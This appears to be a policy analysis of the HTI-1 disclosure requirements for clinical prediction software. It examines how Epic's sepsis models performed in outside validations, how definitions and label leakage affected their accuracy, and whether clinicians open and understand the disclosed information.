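Local testing also depends on information that only the developer may have. To judge whether a sepsis score is right, a hospital has to know whether it predicts sepsis by a particular clinical definition, a diagnosis code on a bill or a doctor's decision to treat. It also needs to know how far ahead the model is meant to warn, which patients the developer excluded and when the software last changed. HTI-1 required developers to disclose some of these facts, such as the value the model outputs and the training population,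 but not every detail that a tester would want. Without these facts, a hospital might test the model against the wrong outcome or fail to notice that a new version had made its last test obsolete.

The demand for local testing is therefore a better argument for adding to the requirement than for ending it. ONC named local testing as one of the benefits it had hoped the attributes would bring. But its proposal contained no new requirements, and the final rule also ends developers' duty to manage their models' risks. Nonalgorithmic concludes that monitoring now falls to hospitals, and that models will go unmonitored wherever hospitals don't do it.

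Many hospitals would find it difficult to test a model on their own patients, because they have too few cases as well as too few staff. If a model flags 40 of 50 septic patients, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. If a small hospital sees only ten cases and the model flags eight, the range is about 49% to 94%, which is too wide to tell a good model from a mediocre one. The hospital could wait for more cases, but the model or the patients might change in the meantime. It could also combine its results with those of similar hospitals or rely on tests done elsewhere. The external validation fields would describe those tests if the developer had any to report.

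## The sepsis models that failed, and what a disclosure would have shown

Epic wrote a document about the Epic Sepsis Model for its hospital customers years before HTI-1 required one. Outside researchers later measured how the model performed on real patients. Comparing their results with Epic's document and with the 31 attributes helps separate the faults that a mandated disclosure could have revealed in advance from those that only a test could find.

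### The Michigan test

Epic released the model in 2018. It is a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted values for about 50 variables and converts the sum into a score. The inputs include laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders, other illnesses and past hospital visits, according to the Healthcare IT News interview *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's trade press report *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

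The software gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 20 minutes. Epic recommended an alert threshold between five and eight, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose six, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

The 2021 validation study covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adult patients at that hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%) even though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

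*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the Michigan study's AUC as 0.63, its sensitivity as 33%, its specificity as 83% and its positive predictive value as 12%. Epic's document had given an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, researcher Karandeep Singh explained that even a team that assessed each patient only at the first alert would have to see eight patients to find one with sepsis.

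Clinicians had already identified many of the cases that the model flagged. In the model's defence, Epic calculated that the tool would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich's news article on the study. Those patients make up 7% of the 2,552 sepsis cases and 22% of the 843 that the model caught. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, reports that nearly 7,000 patients had alerts, so staff would have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to find one whom they might otherwise have missed. A hospital might accept that rate for a condition as deadly as sepsis, provided that its staff kept responding after dozens of alerts from which they learned nothing new.

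### Alerts per 1,000 stays

At a hospital with Michigan's figures, 70 of every 1,000 stays involve sepsis. The model flags 23 of those and misses 47. It also raises false alarms for 158 of the 930 stays without sepsis, or 17%. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to hospitals with other sepsis rates.

| Sepsis rate | Patients with sepsis | Flagged | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
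|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 7 | 13 | 167 | about 4% |
| 7% | 70 | 23 | 47 | 158 | about 13% |
| 15% | 150 | 50 | 100 | 145 | about 25% |

The middle value is slightly higher than Michigan's 12% because the exact sepsis rate there was 6.6%. Staff at the 2% hospital would get about 25 false alarms for every true one, and staff at the 15% hospital about three. The total number of alerts would be similar, at 173 per 1,000 stays in the first hospital and 194 in the second, so neither hospital could judge how useful its alerts were by counting them.

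A hospital that knew the model's sensitivity and specificity, and its own sepsis rate, could do this sum before it switched the model on.

### Results at nine hospitals

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across hospitals, but a research letter by Lyons and colleagues (2023) suggests that they vary. The team tested the model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. It performed worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

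Patel and colleagues obtained results for each of the nine hospitals. The two with the highest sepsis rates, both about 12%, had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. The other seven had sepsis rates of 4% to 8% and AUCs of 0.60 to 0.72. The researchers thought that sepsis might be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that the model might be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases. Those hospitals also tend to have less sepsis, which lowers the positive predictive value. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effect of the sepsis rate from that of cancer or other illnesses.

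Patel and colleagues combined the Michigan and nine-hospital results with those of one later study and got an average AUC of 0.65 over 922,754 patients (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Epic's entire range is above that interval. Nearly all of the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

The gap between Epic's figures and outside results varied by model, so a hospital could not have corrected for it by lowering them all by the same amount. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's general deterioration score, which predicts death or a transfer to intensive care, had an average AUC of 0.79 in outside tests and 0.80 in Epic's own. For Epic's end-of-life planning score, which predicts death within a longer period, the figures were 0.76 in outside tests and 0.89 in Epic's.

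### What counts as a case of sepsis

No single laboratory test identifies sepsis, so anyone who evaluates a model must decide which patients had it and when it began. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and set the start at when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan researchers used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which are based on signs of infection and organ failure in the record.

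Suppose a man's blood pressure and kidney function show sepsis at 8 a.m., his score crosses the alert threshold at noon, and his doctor orders antibiotics at 2 p.m. The alert came two hours early by Epic's method, but four hours late by a method based on his condition. If the hospital billed his stay as pneumonia, Epic's method would not count him as a sepsis case, and the alert would be classed as a false alarm.

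Singh said that hospitals and departments bill differently, and that a model trained on the cases clinicians had already recognised would repeat their mistakes, since "we know that clinicians miss sepsis." He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis.

Evidence from elsewhere supports that reading. Cull and colleagues (2023) tested the original model against diagnosis codes and got an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. But Cull's patients differed from Michigan's, which could also explain part of the gap.

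Dutta and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by applying three definitions of sepsis to the same patients' scores. They used a later version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. The model had been trained on Sepsis-3, a definition common in research that requires organ failure and suspected infection.

| Definition | Used mainly for | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value |
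|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's hospital quality measure | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The definition with the best AUC did not have the best positive predictive value. A vendor could truthfully report any of these rows, but a hospital that wanted to improve its Medicare score would need a different row from a hospital that wanted to treat patients earlier.

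Epic's public reply in 2021 focused on the threshold. It said that the researchers had chosen a low one, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the wards. It also said that each health system had to tune the model before using it. But the threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed more than the 67% of cases that the model already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the gap in AUC, which covers all thresholds. The difference in definitions explains that gap much better.

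### Scores that follow the clinician

A model can also look accurate because its inputs reflect what a doctor already suspects. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, a model that uses antibiotic orders as an input will raise the patient's score. If the patient does have sepsis, the evaluation counts the alert as a success, even though it gave the doctor no new information. Researchers call this label leakage.

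Kamran and colleagues measured its effect on the original Epic model using 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score, as a hospital's alert system in effect does, and changed only the point at which they stopped counting scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
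| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians ordered fluids, antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 has no clinical value, because it includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The 0.62 matches the 2021 result. The bottom row comes closest to what a doctor wants from an early warning, and it shows the model doing no better than chance. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, the same rate as among all patients, so an alert gave no information about a patient's risk.

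The middle row looks better mainly because, in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of those tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. The first was most often a test for lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation.

Predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model because the record contains less information. The typical septic patient had 22 orders on file when clinicians first acted and 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 over the same step, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Lack of data therefore probably explains much of Epic's drop, and the Epic model's use of clinicians' decisions probably explains some of the rest. The evaluation was also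 strict, because a doctor may order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis.

EHRIntelligence's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* reports another study that pointed to the same weakness in timing. Compared with three standard bedside scores, Epic's model was more accurate at high thresholds but gave its warnings later. Epic's director of nursing had said that, in the company's own analysis, the model found about 10% more septic patients within the relevant time window than the SIRS checklist, one of the three scores.

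### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and defined sepsis in the training data by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes. It also let each hospital retrain the model on its own records. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for retraining, which a small hospital might need years to collect.

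The largest test is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). They ran both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the new version locally. To make the sites comparable, they found the threshold that caught 60% of the septic patients at each one.

| Health system | Sepsis rate after exclusions | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
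|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site and every threshold. On the same encounters, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. The new version kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90. Epic's own tests had given AUCs from 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures were a fair guide to the outside results.

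Michigan's row shows how much the positive predictive value depends on the sepsis rate. In the 2021 study, the old model had a specificity of 83% and caught 33% of cases. The new model had the same specificity and caught 60%, but the positive predictive value rose only from 12% to 13% because a smaller share of patients had sepsis. At the earlier sepsis rate of 6.6%, it would have been about 20%. The rate fell partly because the definition of sepsis changed and partly because the researchers had to leave out some patients.

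Those patients met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic had warned that the new model's scores are unreliable in that situation. The exclusion removed 10% to 30% of septic patients, depending on the health system. At Michigan, where 30% were excluded, a threshold that catches 60% of the rest catches only about 42% of all septic patients.

The results may also overstate the model's accuracy. Doctors could see its alerts, which may have led some of them to order a culture and antibiotics, and these count as signs of infection under the Sepsis-3 definition. The researchers found no rise in sepsis rates after the change of model, which makes a large effect unlikely. Their definition also left out anyone whose sepsis went untreated.

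Dutta's team avoided the first problem by running the model without showing its scores to clinicians. The model's AUC of 0.89 was close to the others, but two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that did not lead to admission, and few of those patients were at risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. Performance before treatment held up better than the old model's had. The AUC did not drop when the team counted scores only up to the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but it fell to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order.

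In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues showed how much a model's results can depend on the method used to evaluate it. They tested the new model, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine's three hospitals in the Boston area. They first used the usual method, which gives each patient a single score, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended as a starting point, the positive predictive value was 14.5%.

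That method relies on hindsight, since nobody on the ward knows in advance which eight hours to look at. It also ignores false alarms from earlier in a septic patient's stay. The team therefore checked, hour by hour, whether the scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. On the same patients, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for some hours to reduce the burden on staff. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm suppressed a later true one.

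Wong and colleagues got better hourly AUCs, 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, but a hospital would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case. They used locally retrained models and a different method, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of its sepsis model in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

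### What Epic had already disclosed

Epic describes each of its models in a "model brief", which customers can read by logging in to its website. It told reporters in 2021 that customers had "complete transparency" into the sepsis model. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of claim in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*. In March 2021, shortly before the Michigan results came out, they collected the briefs for 12 of Epic's most widely adopted models, including the sepsis model. They then checked the briefs against 220 reporting items from 15 published guidelines.

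The median brief contained 39% of the items that applied to it. The sepsis brief met 71% of the items in Sendak's model facts label and 47% of those in Mitchell's model cards. Four reviewers assessed the briefs and agreed 76% of the time. They gave Epic the benefit of the doubt, even crediting a brief with describing local testing if it only told hospitals to contact a support representative.

All 12 briefs defined the outcome the model predicts, described the training data and the intended use, and gave an AUC. Eight gave a positive predictive value, five a sensitivity and only one a specificity. Four described a test on outside data, and four broke down results by patient group. None included a calibration plot or a confidence interval. Lu and colleagues mostly reported totals across the 12 briefs, so their paper shows what the sepsis brief contained only for items that all 12 included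 or all 12 left out.

Epic revised the briefs in response to a draft the researchers circulated. It added confidence intervals, its method for handling missing data and more detail about the algorithms. These changes came more than two years before HTI-1's federal requirement began.

### Matching each fault to an attribute

If HTI-1 had applied when hospitals were adopting the original model, some of the faults would clearly have fit under one of the attributes, while others would not have fit under any.

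| Fault | Source attribute that would have covered it | Already in Epic's documents? | Did it take a test to find? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic trained the model on billed sepsis and timed it by clinicians' actions | The value the model outputs | Yes, since all 12 briefs defined the outcome | No |
| The training data came from three health systems and ended in 2015 | Training population; relevance to the intended setting | At least in outline | No |
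| The inputs included medication orders | None clearly; the field on inputs concerns demographic, social and health status data | Epic's director of nursing named them in an interview | No |
| The AUC was 0.63 at Michigan | Validity in outside data | No; Epic gave 0.76 to 0.83 | Yes |
| The model missed two-thirds of cases, and 88% of alerts were false | Validity, with no required statistic | Uncertain; one brief in 12 gave a specificity | Yes, locally |
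| The predicted risks were poorly calibrated | Validity, with no required statistic | No | Yes, locally |
| The model did worse in hospitals with sicker patients | Known risks and limitations | Uncertain | Yes, at several hospitals |
| It gave little warning before clinicians acted | None; references to outcome studies come closest | Only by implication, from how Epic timed sepsis | Yes, with the times of clinicians' orders |
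| The revised model has no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count | Known risks and limitations | Yes | Only to count the patients affected |

Epic's documents mostly described how it built the model and lacked the figures that would have shown the consequences. A data scientist who read that Epic used clinicians' actions to date the onset of sepsis could have suspected that the model would lag behind clinicians. A ward nurse could hardly have inferred this, and even the data scientist could not have known that the AUC would fall to 0.47.

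The strongest case for HTI-1 here is its fields on outside testing. Eight of the 12 briefs did not describe any such test, and a hospital may not notice the omission. A field marked as unavailable would have been much harder to overlook.

But the same field could have misled hospitals. When the Michigan results came out, Epic pointed to earlier research in which the model had predicted sepsis accurately. Epic could have met the requirement by citing that research as its outside validation. Certification bodies would not have asked whether the research used billing codes or counted scores from after treatment had begun. HTI-1's wording would also have allowed a vendor to report the revised model's AUC as 0.86 and leave out the 0.62 from the same patients.

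A few changes to the fields would have made them much more useful. HTI-1 could have required sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value at the recommended threshold, along with the sepsis rate in the test data. A hospital could then have repeated the calculation for 1,000 stays with its own rate. HTI-1 could also have required developers to say how they defined and timed the outcome for each result, and to report performance on scores from before clinicians acted. Epic could have calculated that performance from its own data.

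### What only local testing could reveal

Some of the figures depend on the hospital, so no developer could have supplied them on any disclosure form. The threshold that caught 60% of septic patients was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% if it had used Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would have had many more false alarms if they had used Michigan's. At Epic's suggested starting point of 25, the model would have caught fewer than 60% at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three hospitals, and a hospital could not have predicted from the developer's document which would happen there.

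The limitation on first-hour scores shows how disclosure and testing can complement each other. Epic told its customers that the model needed a blood count, but it could not tell them how quickly their own laboratories returned results, and therefore whether the limitation would affect 10% of their septic patients or 30%. A hospital could learn this from its own records without running the model, but it would have to know about the limitation to think of looking.

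A hospital also has to test on its own data whether alerts arrive before staff act. That depends on how quickly staff recognise sepsis, so the same score could give early warning on one ward and be redundant on another where staff recognise it sooner. Trials of sepsis alerts in use measure treatment and deaths, so they can reveal differences that accuracy figures don't capture.

ONC's list in HTI-1 included fields for such findings, under validity and fairness "in local data". But the rule had no mechanism for sharing one hospital's results with others.

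Outside test results would have been the most valuable disclosure for a small hospital. By the time the requirement began in January 2025, outside teams had published results for the original model from Michigan and from nine other hospitals, and the analysis of scores before treatment was almost a year old. A hospital with ten sepsis cases a year could not have reproduced any of it. If the outside validation field had included those studies, its staff would have learned that the AUC was sometimes as low as 0.54 and that the model did worst in hospitals with the sickest patients. HTI-1 had a field for who ran each outside test, which suggests that independent studies could count, but it did not require developers to include unfavourable ones. Because only customers can open Epic's briefs, outsiders cannot easily check whether Epic included them.

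## Whether clinicians open and understand the disclosed information

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often clinicians open the source attributes. ONC and its critics have based their arguments about use mostly on what their contacts told them. The closest evidence comes from usability tests, developers' reports on other software features, and interviews with clinicians about a similar model.

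A disclosure can change how a nurse responds to a sepsis alert only if her hospital gives her access to it. She then has to notice the link, open it, read as far as the relevant field and understand it. She also has to remember the information when the next alert arrives, perhaps weeks later.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a hospital gives all 200 of its ward nurses access. If half notice the link and 40% of those open it, 40 nurses remain. If half of those remaining are then lost at each of the next three steps (reading, understanding and remembering), five nurses will have the information in mind at the next alert. If the hospital instead printed "about one alert in six is correct" beside the score, nurses would not have to find a link, open it or remember the figure. With the same losses at reading and understanding, 50 nurses would have the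 information when they needed it.

### Why there are no public counts

The most likely source of counts of how often clinicians open the disclosed information was the annual real world testing of certified software. This testing covers decision support, according to ASTP/ONC's web page *Real World Testing*. But the 2025 tests came too early to include most products. They covered software certified by 31 August 2024, while developers had until 31 December to certify to the new decision support criterion. Developers that certified between those dates would first have had to test it in 2026.

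But ASTP/ONC's *Real World Testing Condition and Maintenance of Certification Requirements Enforcement Discretion Notice* (2025), dated 30 June, waived the 2026 plans and most of the 2025 results. The tests might not have filled the gap anyway, because the law requires them to check interoperability and lets developers choose their own measures. A company could have counted the alerts its software raised and ignored the attributes.

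The results developers did publish for 2025 show that they can count such things. Oracle Health (2026) logs transactions in its customers' live systems with a tool that tracks activity in near real time. Elation Health's *2025 Real World Testing Results Report* uses audit logs from its primary care record. Both companies reported low use where they found it. Fifteen of Oracle Health's customers completed a bulk data export during the year, and Elation Health recorded five calls to one of its interfaces in the first quarter.

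eClinicalWorks' *Real World Testing* (2026) covers 16 criteria, far more than ONC still expected, though not decision support. The company queried its customers' systems every month. It found 23 exports of a single patient's full record in the first half of 2025, against roughly 25 million new prescriptions a month. A developer could have published an equally unflattering number for the attributes.

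Epic's customers reconciled 66 million medications in 2024 from 135 million incoming documents, or about one for every two documents. ONC had cited the 66 million as evidence of routine use. eClinicalWorks' monthly figures for 2025 add up to about 11,000 medications from 10.6 million documents, or one for every 970. The two companies may count differently, and eClinicalWorks mainly serves outpatient practices, but the gap is so wide that generalising from one company about how clinicians use a feature is still risky.

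Someone would also have to check the figures. eClinicalWorks reports exactly 24,949,661 new prescriptions for each of four consecutive months, which is very unlikely to be correct. Elation Health reports 1.3 million requests out of 184 million as .007%, but the correct share is 0.7%.

The number of people who opened the disclosed information would also be hard to interpret alone, because hospitals decide who has access. Suppose a hospital logs nine people opening the sepsis model's attributes in a year. That would be three-quarters of those with access if the hospital limited it to a committee of 12, but less than 1% if it gave access to 1,200 clinicians. Researchers would need to know how many people had access, their roles and how many alerts they received. Hospitals and developers hold those records.

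The only evidence against the developers' claim that clinicians lack the time to engage with the attributes is also testimony. WEDI (2026) consulted its members at an event on 3 February and reported that physicians had found the requirement valuable when deciding whether to buy, install and use AI. It did not say how many physicians said so. Both accounts could be true, since a doctor could read about a model before her practice buys it and never look at the information again during a shift.

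### Finding and opening the attributes

Once a hospital has granted access, how easily clinicians can reach the attributes depends on the software's design. In a test script on OpenEMR's *Safety-enhanced design (MU3)* page, users of that open-source health record reach them through an information icon beside a reminder. That makes the attributes about as easy to reach as they can be without being displayed automatically.

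The most detailed published timing comes from a test of a small orthopaedic record system, reported in Gillam Compliance and Consulting Associates' *EHR Usability Test Report of ONLI Orthopedics v1* (2026). In April 2026, the compliance consultancy gave 16 tasks to nine clinicians and one office manager. Four of the ten had never used the product, and all ten completed every task.

| Task | Steps on the best path | Mean time |
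|---|---|---|
| View a medication order | 4 | 11 seconds |
| View a patient's demographic record | 5 | 22 seconds |
| Record a new patient | 14 | 129 seconds |
| Open the source attributes of an evidence-based tool | 7 | 295 seconds |
| Change those attributes | 8 | 276 seconds |
| Switch on a predictive tool | 8 | 285 seconds |
| Give feedback on an alert and export it | 11 | 330 seconds |

Participants took nearly five minutes to open the attributes, about 27 times as long as they took to view a medication order. Each step took about 42 seconds, compared with less than three seconds for the medication order, so they may have spent part of the time reading or searching the screen. They still rated the task four out of five for ease.

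The consultancy reports that participants took an average of 295 seconds to open the attributes, with no spread. Ten people, aged from their twenties to their seventies, can't all have taken exactly the same time, so the reported spread is wrong and the average may be too. The test also used an evidence-based tool, which has 13 attributes, whereas a predictive one has 31. The moderator told participants to open the attributes, so their perfect success rate shows that they could find them when asked, not that they would look unprompted.

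Five minutes per model is a rough figure, but it is a lot to ask in the middle of a shift. Opening each model's attributes once is more reasonable. At a hospital with 20 covered models, this would take each nurse about 98 minutes, and all 200 nurses about 330 hours in total. One informatics specialist could do it in a morning and tell the nurses what mattered.

Interviews suggest that clinicians can overlook information even when it is one click away. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 clinicians about CONCERN, a model that estimates which inpatients are deteriorating. It shows a green, yellow or red circle on the list of patients. Clicking the circle opens a page with the factors behind that patient's score, a trend line and links to learn more about how the model was developed.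 Clinicians on the participating units had received training, and those interviewed had used the system for one to six months. Yet one physician, asked about judging a score, said "I think there's a way to review" what went into it. This is only one person's remark, but it suggests that training and easy access may not be enough to make clinicians familiar with the information.

### Understanding what the fields mean

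HTI-1 required complete descriptions in plain language, but a clear statement about performance can still mislead. At Tufts, Epic's revised sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86 but a positive predictive value of only 14.5%. A doctor might take the AUC to mean that 86 of every 100 alerts are correct, when about 15 are.

Sensitivity and specificity are easier to define, but a nurse would still need her ward's sepsis rate to work out how often an alert is correct. Given the revised model's sensitivity and specificity at Oregon Health & Science University, roughly one alert in four is correct at the university's sepsis rate, but only one in 11 at a rate of 2%. ONC allowed hospitals to edit the attributes, so a hospital with an analyst could do the calculation once and add a line such as "about one alert in 11 is correct here" to the record, though this would help only the clinicians who opened it.

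The orthopaedic usability test did not check whether participants understood what they had opened. Research on trust offers some indirect evidence. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study by Diprose and colleagues in which physicians were more likely to trust a model when they understood its logic and could explain it. They also cite research suggesting that telling clinicians a model's overall accuracy is not enough to establish trust. Both studies examined trust in simulated systems, and trust can rise without any improvement in clinicians' judgement about which alerts to follow.

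### What clinicians say they need

Schwartz and colleagues interviewed eight physicians, a physician assistant and eight nurses after CONCERN had gone live at two Mass General Brigham hospitals. The interviews averaged 39 minutes and were not limited to adopters, which reduces the risk of hearing only from enthusiasts. No new themes emerged after the eleventh interview, and nurses and prescribers gave similar answers. But 14 of the 17 worked at one hospital, and their average age was 31, so older clinicians may want something different.

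The researchers grouped the influences on trust into five themes: accuracy, understandability, evidence, fairness and whether a prediction leads to an action. The interviews took place before HTI-1, and nobody designed the 31 attributes around them, so comparing the attributes with the themes is a fair test of how well they fit.

| What influenced clinicians' trust | Closest source attributes | What is missing |
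|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the score and their own view of the patient | None | Clinicians can learn this only by using the model |
| Sound methods and data | Training population; relevance to the setting; validity in test data | A required set of statistics |
| Clinicians' involvement | None | Any field about it |
| An explanation of how the model works overall | The output; use of demographic, social and health status data | The other inputs and their weight |
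| An explanation of this patient's score | None | The attributes describe the model, not the patient |
| Whether the system recommends a specific action | Type of output; intended use | Instructions for responding to an alert |
| Scientific evidence | External validation; outcome studies | Developers could mark these fields as unavailable |
| Colleagues' and their own experience | Results in local data | Developers could mark these fields as unavailable |
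| Fairness | Approach to fairness; bias reduction; fairness results | Required measures or patient groups |

The attributes best match the clinicians' concerns about data and fairness, and least match their concerns about the individual patient, which no standard document about a model could address. CONCERN's click-through page comes closer because it shows which categories of information raised a particular patient's score.

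The rows on evidence show that most of the fields HTI-1 let developers mark as unavailable concern outside tests, local results or patient outcomes, the kinds of information that clinicians in the study described as a basis for trust. Clinicians could take an empty field as a warning only if they opened the page.

Agreement with their own judgement mattered a great deal to some of these clinicians. A nurse said her trust would suffer if a patient she was worried about had a green circle. Agreement mattered less to others because they treated the score as one piece of information among several.

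Judging a model by whether it agrees with the clinician has a serious flaw. A deterioration or sepsis score is most valuable when it catches something she has missed, and in those cases it will disagree with her at first. Staff can also come to trust a model because its output matches what they already think. This could happen with the original Epic model, whose score rose in response to a doctor's own medication orders. CONCERN relies partly on how often nurses check vital signs and write notes, because nurses tend to do both more often when they are worried. Its score therefore partly reflects what the patient's own nurse already thinks, and a doctor who has not seen the patient may learn more from it.

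### Remembering it at the next alert

A nurse who read the disclosure weeks ago will also judge a new alert by her own experience of the model, which is more vivid but a poor guide when she has seen only a few alerts. In the invented hospital, about one alert in six is correct. Among nurses who have each seen six unrelated alerts, about a third will, by chance, have seen no true alarms and may decide that the model is useless. About a quarter will, also by chance, have seen two or more and may think that the model is right at least twice as often as it is.

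This is the best argument for showing a performance figure to clinicians as well as committees. A hospital that has tested the model on thousands of patients knows the rate far better than any one nurse can. But the figure would have to come from local patients and be on the screen when the alert appears. HTI-1 required neither, and although its 31 fields gave hospitals a place to record the figure, each hospital still had to calculate it and decide whether to show it to nurses.

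## Whether reliance changes when clinicians see information about a model

A nurse who has the disclosed information in mind when a prediction appears could use it to choose more carefully which predictions to follow, or she could just follow fewer predictions of every kind.

If 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions are right and 20 are wrong, each way of responding to them would produce the number of correct decisions shown in the table.

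| How clinicians respond | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 90% of all predictions | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Accept 80% of all predictions | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Accept 90% of right ones and 50% of wrong ones | 72 | 10 | 82 |

Lowering acceptance from 90% to 80% for right and wrong predictions alike leads to six fewer correct decisions, because eight of the ten extra rejections are of right predictions. Clinicians in the bottom row accept 82% of predictions overall, almost the same share as those in the middle row, but make 14 more correct decisions. Researchers who record only how often clinicians accept predictions would miss that difference.

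Accepting every prediction would give 80 correct decisions out of 100. Because there are four right predictions for every wrong one, clinicians' own judgement improves on this only if they reject wrong predictions at more than four times the rate at which they reject right ones. A clinician who rejects 10% of the right predictions must reject 40% of the wrong ones to match the result of accepting every prediction.

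General wariness reduces mistakes only when a model is wrong more than half the time. Most sepsis alerts are wrong, but the count above treats all mistakes as equally serious, and missing sepsis is worse than acting on a false alert. In the invented hospital, a ward that dismissed all 230 alerts would be right 190 times but would dismiss correct alerts for 40 patients with sepsis.

Clinicians can receive four kinds of information about a model, and HTI-1 mainly required one of them, fixed facts.

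| Kind of information | Example for a sepsis score | Closest source attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed facts about the model | "Trained on adults in general wards; sensitivity 80%" | Most of the 31 |
| Explanation of one prediction | "High because of a fast pulse and low blood pressure" | None |
| Warning about one prediction | "No blood count yet, so this score is unreliable" | Known risks and limitations, in general terms only |
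| Feedback on past accuracy | "Three of the last 20 alerts on this ward were correct" | Results in local data |

### Fixed facts about the model

Randomised experiments that give clinicians fixed facts about a model are scarce, and no published trial appears to have tested the 31 attributes. The closest test is *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 420 US doctors in family and internal medicine. Each doctor read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A fictional tool called MedAssist then advised for or against prescribing an antidepressant or referring her to a specialist.

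The researchers randomly varied how much the doctors read about the tool. Some read five sentences on how the hospital used it and which patient records it drew on. Others read ten sentences, which also covered where and on what data the developer had trained it, and its AUC.

The extra facts made no significant difference. Doctors who read them rated their confidence in their decision 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, but this gap could be due to chance after correction for testing several outcomes. Ratings of whether the tool had improved the patient's care differed by 0.04 points. Doctors who read the extra facts were also no more or less likely to want the tool in their practice, or to prescribe or refer.

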